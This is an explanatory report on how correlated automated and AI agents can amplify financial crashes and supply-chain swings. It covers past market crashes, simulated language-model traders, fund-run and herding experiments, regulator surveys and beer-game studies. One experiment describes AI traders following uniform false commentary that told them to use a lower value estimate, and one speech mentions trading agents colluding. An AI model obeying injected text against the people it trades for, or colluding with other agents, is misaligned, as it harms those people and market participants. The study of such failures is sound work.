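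Knight's erroneous trades also included both purchases and sales. It bought only about $350 million more than it sold, so it put little pressure on the market as a whole, whereas the portfolio insurers of 1987 sold billions of dollars of stock and futures. Power Peg repeated its orders because it had lost its counter, and the resulting price moves did not cause other firms to send millions of similar orders.

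If ten brokers of Knight's size had run the same router, they might together have lost $4.6 billion, or more if their customers had ordered the same shares. Some might then have been unable to pay for their purchases, and the firms they owed would have faced losses too. Knight instead bore its own losses and a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) announced the penalty in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

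### The four cases compared

| Case | What was shared | What fed back | What stopped it | Was a program defective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | A rule for selling as prices fell | Sales lowered prices, which called for more sales | Probably the Fed's promise, share buybacks and less selling by insurers | No |
| August 2007 | Similar portfolios bought with borrowed money | Losses forced sales, which caused losses elsewhere | Uncertain; perhaps the end of forced selling | Not as far as anyone knows |
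| May 2010 | Small holdings limits and automatic pauses | Volume sped up one seller's program; falling prices drove buyers away | A five-second halt in futures, then the return of buyers | Arguably the seller's, which ignored price |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code, within one firm | Very little outside the firm | Knight stopped sending orders | Yes |

Knight's error, the only clear software defect among these cases, did the least damage to the wider market. Knight could have found it by testing a single server with a single order. A similar test of a portfolio insurance model in 1987 would have found nothing wrong, because the harm depended on how much money other investors were managing in the same way. The seller's program in 2010 falls in between, because it might have passed a test in a busy market, while a test in a thin market, with fast traders passing contracts back and forth,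 might have exposed the loop.

A crash doesn't require a shared policy, either. Kyle and Obizhaeva discuss the crashes of 1987 and 2010 alongside the worldwide market fall of January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale was quietly selling billions of euros of futures that one rogue trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had accumulated. Very large sales accompanied all three declines, and such sales can come from many investors following one rule or from a single desperate seller.

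These famous cases are limited evidence about what thousands of small agents would do. A handful of large institutions did much of the selling in 1987, and 16 accounts did about a third of E-mini trading in the days before the Flash Crash. The cases are also famous because something went wrong, and any estimate of the danger would have to include the thousands of other days when similar programs traded alongside one another without a crash. In the three cases that spread across firms, similarity and feedback occurred together, so researchers can't tell from the records how much damage either would have done alone. To separate them, researchers need a market in which they can change one and hold the other fixed.

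## What experiments with AI trading agents show

Simulated markets give researchers more control than records of real crashes do. The results of three recent experiments with AI traders seem to conflict. In one market, AI traders made prices more accurate until they all read the same false commentary. In a simulated run on a fund, simple learning programs withdrew their money even when the fund was healthy, while language models stayed invested. In a test first given to financial professionals, language models followed the crowd less than the professionals had, partly because the models ignored useful evidence.

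### Trades that correct a price and trades that do not

Ross and colleagues split each trading decision by a language model into two parts. One part responds to mispricing. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, the gap is $20, and a trader who buys because of that gap helps to close it. The researchers estimated how many shares a model bought, on average, for each dollar of gap, and called this number λ (lambda):

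Order = λ × gap + remainder

A model with a λ of 1.5 would buy 30 shares in response to a $20 gap. If it bought 34, perhaps because the price had been rising and it expected the rise to continue, the remainder would be 4. When remainders are correlated across traders, they produce the floor that adding traders cannot lower.

Ross and colleagues measured the correlation by giving seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They ran each scenario five times per model, averaged the answers, removed the part that the gap explained and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. They measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning and by people's votes between chatbots' answers. On both measures, the remainders moved together more closely in pairs of more capable models. Sharing a provider made no detectable difference.

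Averaging across more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. That implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so the average of many traders built on these models would vary about as much as the average of two independent ones.

The evidence for the finding about providers is limited. The paper lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so any seven of them contain only three pairs from the same company. Kim and colleagues, who compared hundreds of models, did find that sharing a developer raised agreement slightly. The evidence for the link with capability is stronger, but each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could affect much of the result.

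A remainder is also not necessarily a mistake, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. If analysts have good reasons to expect a fall, two models that both sell are behaving sensibly, but their sales will still count as correlated remainders. The measured correlation depends on what the researchers have already allowed for, as it does in the comparisons of test answers by Jo and colleagues.

Better models could look more alike without adding any risk. If two models have exactly the same tendency to chase price trends, and random variation between runs makes up half the variance of each one's remainder, their correlation is 0.5. If newer versions are steadier, so that random variation makes up only a tenth, the correlation rises to 0.9. The shared tendency and the floor stay the same size, because the total variance falls as the correlation rises. Ross and colleagues point out that capability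 can have these opposing effects, but they report a single floor for the whole set of models. Their experiment is good evidence that more capable models act more alike, but weaker evidence that they are more dangerous together.

Using several companies' models might lower the floor, but only partly. Ross and colleagues divide the remainder into a component shared by one family of models, a component shared by all the traders because of their common circumstances, and random variation. If these have variances of 3, 3 and 4, the correlation is 0.6 between two traders from the same family and 0.3 between two from different families. Mixing families does not reduce the component that all the traders share. In their simulation, that component arose mainly because all the AI traders started with the same cash and the same number of shares, so they ran out at about the same time.

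### A market with true and false commentary

Ross and colleagues then ran a market in which AI traders could move the price of one asset. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and fell to $90 two thirds of the way through. Some traders used a language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. In each round, the price moved in proportion to the average order.

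These rules create a feedback loop that can shrink errors. If each trader buys λ shares per dollar of gap, and the price moves by δ dollars for each share in the average order, then, leaving out the remainders:

New gap = (1 − δλ) × old gap

When δλ is 0.5, a gap of $20 becomes $10, then $5, then $2.50. When δλ is above 1, the price overshoots, and above 2 each overshoot is larger than the last. At 2.5, a share that was $20 too cheap becomes $30 too expensive and then $45 too cheap. In a thin enough market, traders who all know the right value could still make the price swing further and further from it.

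In the simulation, the price followed the true value more and more closely as AI traders replaced random ones, whichever of the three models the researchers used. With only AI traders, the average distance between price and value was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best and also had the highest λ, meaning it traded hardest against mispricing, while Sonnet had the lowest. Similarity among the traders helped in this market because the view they shared was correct.

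In the next test, every AI trader read the same eight comments in each round. All eight claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the traders to use a lower one. In comparison runs, the traders read ordinary market talk with no consistent direction.

With the ordinary talk, every order from an AI trader pushed the price towards the true value. With the false comments, the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68 percent for the Gemini model, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet, which was worse than chance. Pricing became less accurate as the number of AI traders rose. When they made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

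Suppose an asset is worth $120 and trades at $100. A trader should buy it, but one who believes the comments and cuts the estimate by a quarter values it at $90 and sells. If nothing else were driving the selling, it would stop once the price reached $90, and the price would stay wrong for a long time. In 1987, by contrast, each sale gave portfolio insurers a reason to sell more.

The figure of five to seven times needs some care because it is a comparison with random traders, which cannot read the comments. Human traders who saw eight unanimous comments from apparently knowledgeable people might have sold too. The experiment included no human traders or traders that followed fixed rules, so it can't show that language models are easier to mislead than the people they might replace. The comments also included an instruction, so the test measured obedience as well as judgement.

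Prices became more volatile as the share of AI traders rose, even with the ordinary talk. Some of this volatility is harmless, because a price has to move to follow an asset's value from $100 to $120.

Three models and one asset are a small base for conclusions about real markets. Ross and colleagues ran each version of the first market five times and each version of the second only three times. The models were small or mid-sized, and no run mixed AI traders from different companies. In a real market, some investors could have checked the commentary against company accounts or the prices of similar shares, and profited by betting against anyone who believed it.

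### A run on a healthy fund

Another experiment left out the commentary and gave investors a reason to worry about one another. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, summarises the study, which first appeared as a European Central Bank working paper in 2025. Each AI investor in a simulated mutual fund had to decide whether to redeem its shares (take its money out) or stay. The researchers varied the strength of the economic fundamentals behind the fund.

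Some investors were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error and represented the reinforcement learning common in algorithmic trading. All of them redeemed, even when fundamentals were strong and they had no reason to leave. Language models in the same position never redeemed when fundamentals were strong.

Anand and colleagues trace the programs' behaviour to what Denrell and March called the "hot stove effect" in 2001. Someone who burns a hand on a hot stove may avoid all stoves afterwards, and so never discover that most are cold. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of what each action pays and updates it after trying that action:

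New estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payoff − old estimate)

Suppose staying in the fund pays 10 nine times out of ten and nothing when the fund defaults, for an average of 9, while redeeming always pays 6. A program that starts with the correct estimate of 9 and a learning rate of 0.5 will cut that estimate to 4.5 after a single default. That is less than 6, so the program redeems. It learns nothing about staying while it redeems, so the estimate remains at 4.5. The program could recover if it occasionally stayed in the fund at random. A lower learning rate would also help, since at 0.1 it would take four defaults in a row to push the estimate below 6.

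The programs in the fund experiment all learned the same harmful behavior because they used the same learning method, Q-learning. They did not copy one another or share a data feed. All of them did worse by coordinating. Anand and colleagues contrast this with studies in which pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high, which benefits the companies that use them.

The language models had a different problem when fundamentals were neither strong nor weak. In that range, an investor should do what the others will do, whether that is staying or redeeming. Identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so the number of redemptions became hard to forecast. A fund manager who can't forecast redemptions has to keep more cash idle or risk having to sell assets in a hurry.

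Anand and colleagues found that giving each language model its own imprecise information about the fundamentals partly solved the problem. The models' beliefs became more alike, which led them to take the same action. The Q-learning programs ignored the information.

The language models in this experiment did not learn from their payoffs. A company that used them for real trading might well retrain them on past results or give them a record of earlier losses, and it is unclear whether they would then develop the same tendency to avoid staying invested. The fund is also a simple game with two choices, so the results are more useful for explaining how a run could start than for estimating how likely one is.

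### Do language models follow the crowd?

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with financial professionals in 2009. In both versions, traders take turns choosing whether to buy, sell or not trade an asset whose price starts at 50. In the simpler treatment, everyone knows the asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and gets a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time. After each trade, a market maker adjusts the price to reflect what the trade reveals.

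The price already includes the information in earlier trades, so a trader in the simpler treatment should always follow the hint. The professionals did so fully in 46 percent of decisions. The language models Hansen and Lee tested (two versions of Claude, a Llama model and Amazon's Nova Pro) did so in 61 percent on average. The professionals herded in about 5 percent of decisions, meaning they followed the majority whatever their own hint. The models never herded, although they sometimes traded against the majority regardless of the hint.

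In the second treatment, there is only a 15 percent chance that the asset's value has changed. Traders with a hint know that it has, but the market maker does not and so adjusts the price too cautiously. Earlier trades then contain information that the price does not yet reflect, so herding can be the most profitable choice.

| Type of decision in the second treatment | Professionals | Language models | Language models prompted to maximise profit |
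|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the private hint | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herd when herding pays | 4.1% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Herd when herding does not pay | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

The models could have profited from herding in more than a third of their decisions but never did. One of Hansen and Lee's examples shows why. After four purchases, one sale and one turn without a trade, the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad hint meant the asset had a 30 percent chance of being worth 100, so it valued the asset at 30 and concluded that it should sell.

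But each earlier purchase suggests that the buyer had a good hint. Four purchases and one sale amount to three more good hints than bad ones, and Claude's own bad hint reduces the difference to two. If hints are right 70 percent of the time, the odds in favour of the higher value are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which makes the asset worth about 84. Hansen and Lee's exact figure is 83, because a few earlier traders may have acted without a hint. Both figures are above the price of 62, so Claude should have bought.

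The models therefore avoided herding partly because they shared a flaw, which was that they tended to leave the trading history out of their calculations. This happened to make the market calmer because each trader's hint was different. But when Hansen and Lee prompted the models to make profit-maximising decisions, as a trading firm would have good reason to do, herding rose from zero to nearly half of all decisions and the average payoff almost quadrupled.

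Another variation exposed a bias that the models may have picked up from human writing. When a green hint meant good news and a red one bad news, the models followed their hints 98.5 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, the models followed them 51 percent of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they bought on bad news or sold on good. If a data supplier in a real market changed how it labelled its signals, every customer's agents that read them might make the same mistake.

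### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the traders knew | How they decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | The same commentary | Language models | Better pricing with ordinary talk, much worse with false comments |
| Anand and colleagues | The same fund | Trial and error | Runs even on a healthy fund |
| Anand and colleagues | The same fund | Language models | No runs on a healthy fund, unpredictable otherwise |
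| Hansen and Lee | A different hint for each trader | Language models | Less herding than professionals, unless told to maximise profit |

Most of the apparent conflict between Ross and colleagues and Hansen and Lee comes from how information was distributed among traders. When hints are independent and right 70 percent of the time, two traders get opposite hints in 42 percent of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so traders who follow their hints will often be on opposite sides of the market. If everyone had received the same hint, they would have bought or sold together without herding, so trading can be highly correlated even when herding is low.

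Private information had the opposite effect in the fund, where it made language models act more alike. Without it, the models disagreed because they had nothing to help them guess what others would do. A hint about the fundamentals gave each model a reason to expect others to stay or leave, and the hints mostly pointed the same way because they all described the same fund.

Part of the difference also comes from how the agents learn. A Q-learning program's bad experiences change what it does next, whereas a language model that only reads a prompt starts afresh each time. Language models therefore avoid the hot stove effect, but they depend heavily on what is in the prompt, as both the false commentary and the instruction to maximise profit showed. A firm that reads about only one of these experiments could easily draw the wrong lesson.

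Real trading firms probably fall somewhere between these designs. They buy many of the same news feeds but also pay for research that others don't have. Researchers would need to know how much of an agent's input is common to all firms to say which experiment resembles the market more.

### Would AI make a crisis faster?

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in a 2024 article, *AI Financial Crises*, that AI will make financial crises faster. None of the three experiments tested this, because their traders acted in rounds with no clock. Hansen and Lee also cite the article for the concern that investors who use the same models will trade alike.

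The argument about speed is plausible because the first to sell usually gets the best price. If five funds each hold $100 million of the same bond, and each fund's sale lowers the price by 5 percent of its starting level, the first fund to sell receives $100 million and the last receives $80 million. If four of them use agents that can decide in a minute, the fifth risks selling last if it waits two days for its investment committee to meet. It may hand the decision to an agent too, even if its managers would prefer that everybody waited.

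The five funds may get lower prices if they sell the same bonds over five minutes instead of two days, because some buyers who would have appeared within two days may not appear in time. But agents may also be quick to notice when a price has fallen too far, and prices in the Flash Crash rebounded almost as fast as they fell.

### What real portfolios can show

Outside the laboratory, Meng and Chen found that the holdings of large American investors have grown more alike as AI has spread, though this trend alone doesn't show that AI caused the similarity. Similar holdings helped losses spread between funds in August 2007.

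Portfolios can become more similar without anybody making a decision. Suppose two funds have only one holding in common, a chipmaker that makes up 10 percent of each. If the chipmaker's share price triples while everything else stays flat, it will make up 25 percent of both. More investors may also have started copying a market index, or bought technology shares because they had read about AI rather than because they used it. Many other things have risen over time along with AI use and portfolio similarity.

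A more convincing test would look at funds that adopted AI at different dates. If a fund's trades became more like those of other AI users soon after it adopted AI, and not before, a general rise in technology shares could not easily explain the change. Early adopters might still differ from the other funds in other ways.

Similar strategies can cause trouble without any AI. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds that borrow to make similar trades in several countries' government bonds. When these funds cut their positions, they contributed to a rise in French bond yields. The effects on other markets were limited, and British government bonds continued to trade normally.

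### How much firms let AI agents do

Few financial firms currently let the newer kind of AI agent trade unsupervised. The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the answers of the 105 firms that completed the full version of the survey.

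| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two percent of 105 firms is about two firms. No more than 9 percent were using agents, or planned to within the next year, to execute trades, make payments or approve outcomes for customers. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on a Financial Times report, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

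The survey describes only the firms that chose to answer, not the whole industry, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. It also counts firms rather than money, so a small percentage of firms could include a very large trader. Ten respondents accounted for 43 percent of all the AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

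Despite the low figures, algorithms based on machine learning may already make most trades. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that they account for 60 to 70 percent of share trading by volume in the United States and other major markets. A bank that would never let a language model place an order may have used such algorithms for years. The Q-learning result may therefore be more relevant to today's markets than the results for language models, although the programs in the experiment are much simpler than a commercial trading system.

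Human approval also protects against correlated errors less than it might seem to. If 100 fund managers ask the same model about the same news and most take its advice, their trades will be correlated even though a person approved each one. Kohli's estimate of about two effective investors was for people who only took advice. Firms may also be getting that advice from few sources, since Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest suppliers of access to AI models made up 54 percent of the supplier relationships in the survey.

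Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited in November. The committee wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. It also recognised that agents could amplify a crisis while working exactly as intended, much as the high-frequency traders of 2010 seem to have done. In her speech *Agents of change*, deputy governor Sarah Breeden gave the Bank's view that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

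Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the committee, devoted a speech to the subject that month. He placed AI agents in a long history of delegation, in which people have always risked appointing someone whose aims differ from their own. He warned that trading agents might collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). But Hall stressed good governance and compliance with existing regulations, and did not ask for new ones. In an earlier speech, which FIN summarised, he had raised the possibility of a "brittle and highly correlated" market.

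American officials have similar worries. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that in November Michael Barr named herd-like behaviour by AI models as a danger. In a survey for the Federal Reserve, 87 percent of contacts cited AI as a notable risk to the financial system. Their concerns included cyberattacks and a fall in AI companies' earnings, so the figure doesn't show how many were worried about trading agents.

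Central banks are now running their own experiments. The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that it was using simulations to study how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The partners want to learn what makes the managers' decisions more or less correlated.

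Comparing AI managers with managers that follow fixed rules should be more informative than comparing them with random traders, provided that the AI and rule-based managers receive the same news. To separate the effects of similarity from those of feedback, the project could run each group twice, once with trades that affect prices and once with trades that don't. If the models make the same mistakes in both versions but large losses appear only when their trades affect prices, regulators would have a reason to concentrate on slowing the feedback. If the losses are just as large when trades don't affect prices, slowing the market would do little, and regulators would do better to start with the shared information or the shared model.

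## Supply chains: when every ordering agent misreads demand the same way

Companies in a supply chain react mostly to orders, whereas trading agents react to prices. A factory usually sees a distributor's orders rather than sales to shoppers. Those orders depend on a wholesaler's orders, which depend on what shops expect to sell. Each company adds its own guess about future demand, so a small misreading in the shops can become a large one at the factory, and weeks may pass before anyone notices.

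### Why orders vary more than sales

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) defines the bullwhip effect as the tendency of orders to a supplier to vary more than sales to the buyer, with the distortion growing at each step away from the customer. Procter & Gamble noticed that distributors' orders for nappies varied more than consumer demand could explain. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' orders for printers varied more than customer demand, and orders for the company's integrated circuits varied even more.

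Lee and colleagues begin with a shop that does not cause the bullwhip effect. Its past sales don't help predict future sales, its supplier never runs out, placing an order costs nothing and prices never change. The shop's best policy is to restock to the same level each time, so if it sells 40 crates, it orders 40. Dropping these conditions one at a time gives four causes of the effect.

| Cause | What a sensible buyer does | What the supplier sees |
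|---|---|---|
| Updated forecasts | Takes a good week as a sign of more to come and orders extra | A rise larger than the rise in sales |
| Rationing | Orders more than it needs when it expects a shortage | Demand that vanishes when the shortage ends |
| Batching | Saves up orders to spread a fixed cost, such as a truck | One big order, then weeks of nothing |
| Price changes | Stocks up during a discount | A surge followed by a lull |

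The buyers in this account are all rational. Sterman had earlier proposed a different explanation in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), based on a study of people playing the beer game, a management exercise from MIT. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the factory decides how much beer to brew, and the other players decide how much to order from the next one up the chain. The beer takes several weeks to arrive. The players may not talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed but not yet delivered costs $1 a week. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5.

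Sterman collected 48 games and kept the 11 with reliable records. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. Sterman fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions and found that the average player took account of only about a third of the beer already on its way. He compares this to a diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once.

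Lee and colleagues agree that players neglect beer on order, but argue that players who don't know the pattern of demand are also justified in treating a jump in orders as information about future demand. This matters for AI agents because a company could test an agent by itself and find that it forgets goods on order, but an agent that is only updating a sensible forecast would pass the test.

### How much forecasting adds

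In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) studied the part of the effect caused by forecasts and delivery times. They set out the mathematics in a book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*.

Suppose a shop's weekly sales vary at random around a constant average, and deliveries take L weeks. The shop forecasts weekly sales by averaging the last p weeks, and keeps enough stock, counting goods on order, to cover L weeks at that rate. Each week it replaces what it has just sold and adjusts for any change in its forecast. As the newest week enters the average and the oldest drops out, the forecast changes by the difference between them divided by p. The stock target changes by L times that amount, so:

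Order = newest sales + (L/p) × (newest sales − oldest sales)

Collecting terms gives (1 + L/p) × newest sales − (L/p) × oldest sales. The two weeks' sales are independent, so the variance of the order is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient:

Variance of orders / variance of sales = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The formula is a lower bound for shops in general, because a shop that also adjusts its safety stock when sales look more or less volatile will have orders at least this variable. If deliveries take two weeks and the shop averages five weeks of sales, the bound is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32, or 2.12.

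If the wholesaler, distributor and factory each apply the same method to the orders they receive, the variance multiplies at every stage. After four stages it is at least 2.12⁴, or about 20, times the variance of customer demand. The typical swing, measured by the standard deviation, is about 4.5 times as large. Averaging ten weeks of sales would reduce the bound to 1.48 per stage and 4.8 over four stages, but the companies would be slower to notice a lasting change in demand.

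The formula assumes that a shop can return unwanted stock at no cost, which few suppliers would accept. Chen and colleagues report that this assumption made little difference in simulations.

### A thousand retailers with one forecast

Errors also add up across companies at the same stage of the supply chain. Suppose 1,000 retailers order from one wholesaler, customer demand is steady, and each retailer's weekly order is typically off by 10 crates. If the errors are unrelated, the total is typically off by 10 × √1,000, or about 316 crates. If the correlation between any two retailers' errors is 0.5, the total is typically off by 10 × √(1,000 + 1,000 × 999 × 0.5), or about 7,075 crates.

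A shared forecasting agent can easily create such a correlation. Suppose half the variance in each retailer's error comes from its own circumstances, such as a miscounted shelf, and half from a forecast that all 1,000 buy from the same provider. The forecast error has a standard deviation of about 7.07 crates per retailer, and because it is identical for all of them, it adds up to about 7,070 crates. The local errors mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about 224 crates. The forecast therefore causes nearly all of the error in the wholesaler's total orders, even though it accounts for only half the variance in each retailer's error.

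This larger swing then travels up the chain. Chen and colleagues proved that the lower bound on amplification is the same for many retailers as for one, even if their demand is correlated. If the wholesaler, distributor and factory all forecast as in the earlier example, and the retailers' errors are unrelated from week to week, the typical swing roughly triples by the time it reaches the factory's own orders. It grows from 316 crates to about 980 with independent retailers, and from 7,075 to about 21,800 with the shared forecast.

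The retailers may still be right to buy the forecast. If it cut each retailer's typical error from 10 crates to 5 but gave them all the same error, every retailer would waste less stock, while the wholesaler's typical swing would rise from 316 crates to 5,000. The retailers resemble Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring firms, except that the wholesaler bears most of the harm. They would have little reason to change anything until the wholesaler ran out of stock or raised its prices. To look for the problem, a wholesaler could check whether many retailers' orders rise together in weeks when shoppers are not buying more.

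### Nike and Cisco in 2001

Nike installed software from i2 Technologies to forecast demand and plan production. It ended up with 5 million pairs of shoes that nobody had ordered and too few of some popular models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste*. Duvall (2001), in *Nikes Supply Woes Could Signal Broader Trend*, reports that Nike estimated the lost revenue at $80 million to $100 million. Its profit for the quarter was $97 million, down from $145 million a year earlier. Nike attributed the drop partly to the new system and partly to weak U.S. shoe sales.

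The two companies disagreed about the cause. Nike's chairman, Phil Knight, complained about what the company had got from its $400 million project. Officials at i2 told Duvall that the trouble had more to do with connecting the software to suppliers' and customers' systems. Nike also said some orders had gone into both its old and new systems, creating duplicates, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit*.

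Dell was using i2's software at the time and keeping less than five days of stock, which suggests that the fault was in Nike's installation. But Dell may have used different parts of the software, and neither Nike nor i2 would say exactly what went wrong. Nike soon found buyers for 84 percent of the excess shoes, and one of its executives later called the episode a "speed bump" in CIO's *Nike Rebounds*. Nike would have had more trouble selling the excess if rival shoemakers had made the same mistake and were selling off their own.

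The networking equipment maker Cisco had a much larger loss. It took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory in the spring of 2001 and later reversed $187 million of it. In its annual report, Cisco said it had stocked up on parts with long delivery times because of earlier shortages, and that demand had then fallen suddenly. Its chief executive, John Chambers, blamed the economy, according to eWeek.

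According to MHL News, Stanford researcher Erica Plambeck thought Cisco's losses would have been much smaller if it had allowed for duplicate orders. Suppose 1,000 customers each need ten routers, and half of them, fearing a shortage, place the same order with two distributors. The manufacturer sees orders for 15,000 routers when its customers want 10,000. Once deliveries catch up, customers cancel the duplicates, and a manufacturer that planned for 15,000 is left with parts for 5,000 extra routers.

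Both explanations are probably partly right. Five chip makers wrote down a combined $660 million or so of inventory in the same slump, according to figures in CFO, so Cisco would probably have lost money even without duplicate orders. But the comparison is imperfect because companies like Cisco buy chips, so inflated router orders can lead to inflated chip orders.

The duplicate orders were a crowding flaw. A customer who orders twice is better protected from a shortage, but when hundreds do so, the manufacturer overestimates demand. The Los Angeles Times (2001) wrote that the slump had proved Chambers wrong to put such faith in software that closely monitored orders. More precise monitoring would have helped little if the orders overstated demand.

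Neither case was a systemic failure caused by AI ordering agents. Nike's problems stayed within one company, and Cisco's customers placed duplicate orders without AI.

### AI agents in the beer game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles in the beer game to language models. Each group of agents played the same 25-week game 30 times. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions.

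| Model in all four roles | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

Without special help, Qwen's costs were 77 percent lower than the students' and GPT-5 mini's were 33 percent lower, while some older models' costs were about twice the students'. A budget that stopped agents from overreacting with huge orders cut costs by another 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama, but only 3 percent for Qwen.

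The wide range of costs is more worrying than the averages. Every game had the same customer demand and instructions, yet the agents' orders differed from game to game, and these differences grew over time and were larger closer to the factory. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip", and it appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week.

The researchers then had the model choose each order by a majority vote among 10 or 100 of its own answers, but the orders varied as much between games as before. They concluded that the model lacked a stable ordering policy. It tended to overreact to unfilled orders or neglect beer already on its way, much as Sterman's players did, and a vote can't remove a mistake that most of the answers share. Small differences that survive the vote change the stock levels, which change later orders.

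However, the 30 games are like 30 separate supply chains facing the same demand. If all 30 bought from one factory, their random differences would partly cancel, unlike correlated errors. The experiment shows that a single company can't rely on such an agent to behave consistently, but it doesn't measure how much copies of the agent would strain a shared supplier.

Researchers could measure this by connecting many chains to one factory, first with copies of one model and then with a mixture of models. Scoring individual games would not reveal it. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a set of business tests for AI agents, includes a 25-step beer game and scores each agent by its total cost.

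Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, provide better evidence that different models share a flaw. They ran 32 games of 20 periods with each of several groups of DeepSeek or GPT models. Customer demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8. The agents knew this, so one period's demand could not help them predict the next. Lee and colleagues' sensible shop would have replaced only what it sold, even after a busy period. But the models' order variance rose by 74 to 82 percent along the chain, whether the agents were all basic models or all stronger reasoning models.

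These agents did not need to update a forecast, so their ordering was harder to justify than that of a buyer facing unknown demand. Their behaviour fits Sterman's explanation better than Lee and colleagues'. It also suggests that switching between these two developers would not remove the tendency, although the stronger models' orders varied less overall.

### When sharing information helps

Sharing can also make a supply chain steadier. In Chen and colleagues' model, if every company sees actual customer sales and uses the same forecast, the delivery times along the chain add up instead of the variances multiplying. With four stages of two weeks each, the factory's orders can be calculated by putting a total delivery time of eight weeks into the formula:

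1 + (2 × 8)/5 + (2 × 8²)/5² = 9.3

Without shared sales data, the figure was at least 20. Sharing the data therefore cuts the variance by more than half, but the factory's orders still vary much more than customer demand.

Experiments support this. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that sharing inventory information reduced but did not eliminate the bullwhip effect in Croson and Donohue's 2006 study of human players. Jiang and colleagues found that sharing this information also made orders less variable in all four of their groups of identical or similarly capable AI agents. For GPT-5, the average variance fell from 31 to 14. When Long and colleagues told every agent the current week's customer demand, costs fell by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. However, adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility made the more advanced models do worse than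 they had with current demand alone.

Even sharing a model can help. Long and colleagues trained one Qwen model on the experience of all four roles and gave each role a copy. The average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the highest cost fell from 2,847 to 1,353. When they trained a separate model for each role, extreme orders persisted. Each separate model also learned only from its own costs, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from sharing a model.

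These benefits come from sharing data along one chain, where companies need to agree on what customers are buying, while the danger comes mainly from errors shared across many chains. In the examples above, giving every stage the sales data would reduce the factory's typical swing by about a third, while a correlation of 0.5 between 1,000 retailers' errors would multiply it by 22. With only ten retailers, the same correlation would multiply it by about 2.3, so a common forecasting agent poses much less risk to a small group.

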